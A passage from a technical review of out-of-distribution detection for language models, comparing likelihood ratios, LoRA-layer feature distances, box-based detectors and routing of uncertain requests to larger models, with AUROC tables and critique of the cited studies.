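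In the spam tests, the 7B likelihood ratio did worse than plain likelihood on text messages, with an AUROC of 86.6% compared with 96.0%. Spammers often misspell words to get past filters. Both models assign these words low probability, so much of the evidence that a message is spam cancels out in the ratio. On the Enron emails, the ratio did far better than plain likelihood, at 99.1% compared with 72.1%.

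Zhang and colleagues used LoRA for most of their models, which means the ratio takes less memory to deploy than GNOME. Switching off the adapters recovers the base model, so the system needs two passes through the network but only one full set of weights.

### Judging a question by its answer

The ratio proved less dependable for chatbots that specialise in one subject. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematics, law and medicine. These models can give odd answers outside their subject. For example, when asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated what share of the states had them and gave 30 as its final answer.

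The researchers therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question and computed the ratio in four ways. The table shows AUROC in per cent, with general yes-or-no questions as the OOD data.

| Fine-tuned model | Question only | Answer only | Question and answer | Answer, given the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.0 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 75.1 |
| Law | 38.7 | 88.8 | 26.9 | 13.1 |
| Medicine | 92.7 | 80.1 | 90.7 | 35.2 |

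The best version of the ratio differs from model to model. Zhang and colleagues favour the ratio for the answer alone because it never scores below chance (50%) in their main results, though in their full results it falls to 49.6% in one test of a 13B mathematics model.

They attribute the failure of the question-only ratio to short, uninformative questions. That would explain an AUROC near 50%, but not one of 13%, where the score usually ranks general questions as more typical than mathematical ones. An engineer without OOD questions to test on could not tell which version to use, or whether its ranking was backwards.

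### Detectors that read the LoRA layers

LoRA adapters provide another set of features. Each adapter multiplies its input by a matrix *A*, which reduces 4,096 numbers to 16, and then by a matrix *B*, which expands them again. In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) used the 16 numbers that *A* produces. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, with two adapters in each of the 32 layers. Joining the numbers from all the adapters gives each token a vector of 32 × 2 × 16 = 1,024 entries (the paper prints 2,048), and they averaged these vectors over the tokens.

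The table compares these features with those from the last layer of the same fine-tuned model, also averaged over tokens. The figures are AUROC in per cent. The relative distance used a second medical dataset as its background.

| OOD questions | Last layer, Mahalanobis | Last layer, relative | LoRA, Mahalanobis | LoRA, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 42.8 | 68.8 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
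| Anatomy | 31.2 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 76.2 |
| College biology | 77.4 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 99.8 |
| Computer science | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.3 |
| Professional law | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

LoRA features greatly improve detection on the medical questions but make no difference on computer science or law. However, they come from all 32 layers, while the features they are compared with come only from the last. Some of the gain may come from using more layers, which had already helped Xu, Ren and colleagues' detector in 2021.

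The clinical and anatomy questions are close to a background shift, because they cover the same subject as MedMCQA but come from a different collection. Mahalanobis distance on last-layer features ranks them as more in-distribution than the MedMCQA questions, so large fine-tuned models may have the same weakness as small ones. Salimbeni and colleagues did not test the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may not be the cause.

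Distance was also a weak predictor of whether the model's answers were right. On MedMCQA itself, Mahalanobis distance on LoRA features separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 53.1%. The uncertainty of the model's answer gave 55.4%, and the two combined gave 58.9%.

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) also takes features from a LoRA layer but replaces the distance with boxes. It groups the fine-tuning questions into clusters and draws a box around each cluster. The detector flags a new question if its vector falls outside every box. Boxes are easy to inspect, but they don't capture correlations. If a cluster contains (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), the tightest box around it also includes (0, 2), which is far from the line through those points.

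### Sending uncertain requests to a large model

A large model can also be asked directly whether a request is out of scope. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) prompted Claude, Anthropic's language model, to label CLINC150 requests or mark them as out of scope. Claude caught 85.6% of the out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. Its F1 was 85.0%, compared with 73.0% for RoBERTa.

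This RoBERTa was a weak baseline. Its scores imply that about 98% of the requests it flagged were out of scope, so it probably flagged too few. Podolskiy and colleagues' RoBERTa detected 92.7% of out-of-scope requests while flagging 5% of known ones. On the standard test set, with 4,500 known and 1,000 out-of-scope requests, those rates give an F1 of about 86%, slightly better than Claude's.

Running a large model on every request takes a lot of computation, so *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses one only for difficult cases. A fine-tuned DistilBERT first classifies each request. A second program then reconstructs the request's feature vector from typical ID vectors, and if the error is large, the request goes to Llama 3.1 8B. Llama receives descriptions of DistilBERT's three most likely intents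 and either picks one or answers that none fits.

Zaera and colleagues fine-tuned Llama with LoRA on five requests per intent. They needed no real out-of-scope examples because, for each known request, they made a second version that offered three wrong intents and had "out of scope" as the correct answer.

Fine-tuning also helped here, raising the share of out-of-scope requests caught from 40.3% to 69.8% when every request from the company's own booking system was sent to Llama. Precision stayed at about 51%. On three public datasets, average F1 was 76.1% when the system sent most uncertain requests to Llama and 75.7% when it sent all requests, so sending fewer requests did not lower average F1.

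However, Llama can only detect the out-of-scope requests that the system sends to it, and the system chooses these using DistilBERT's fine-tuned features. With the strictest threshold, the system sent Llama 70% of the out-of-scope requests on one dataset and gave the other 30% an ordinary intent. If DistilBERT's features fail to show that a text comes from a new source, as RoBERTa's did in Chen and colleagues' tests, a stronger second model cannot correct the mistake.

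### Which models remain untested

The direct comparison of features before and after fine-tuning covers few models. Liu and colleagues tested only OPT, LLaMA and LLaMA 2, which Meta released in 2022 and 2023. They did not fine-tune the 65B LLaMA model, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning would still help a model that already detects most unseen intents.

Evidence on newer families comes mostly from small models. Saghir tested Qwen3-0.6B and four other models with 360 million to 4 billion parameters, all without fine-tuning. In 19 of 20 comparisons, a model's AUROC was on the same side of 50% as the other models' on the same task, so changing the model rarely fixed a backwards ranking. Zaera and colleagues tested two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but only as judges that read the request.

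None of these studies compares features before and after fine-tuning in the larger Qwen3, Llama 4 or DeepSeek models. Many of these are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, so a detector could use the feature vector at the last token of the request or at the last token before the answer, and the two may contain different information. Outside researchers cannot read the feature vectors of commercial models such as Claude and Gemini, so they can test only detectors that work from the model's output.
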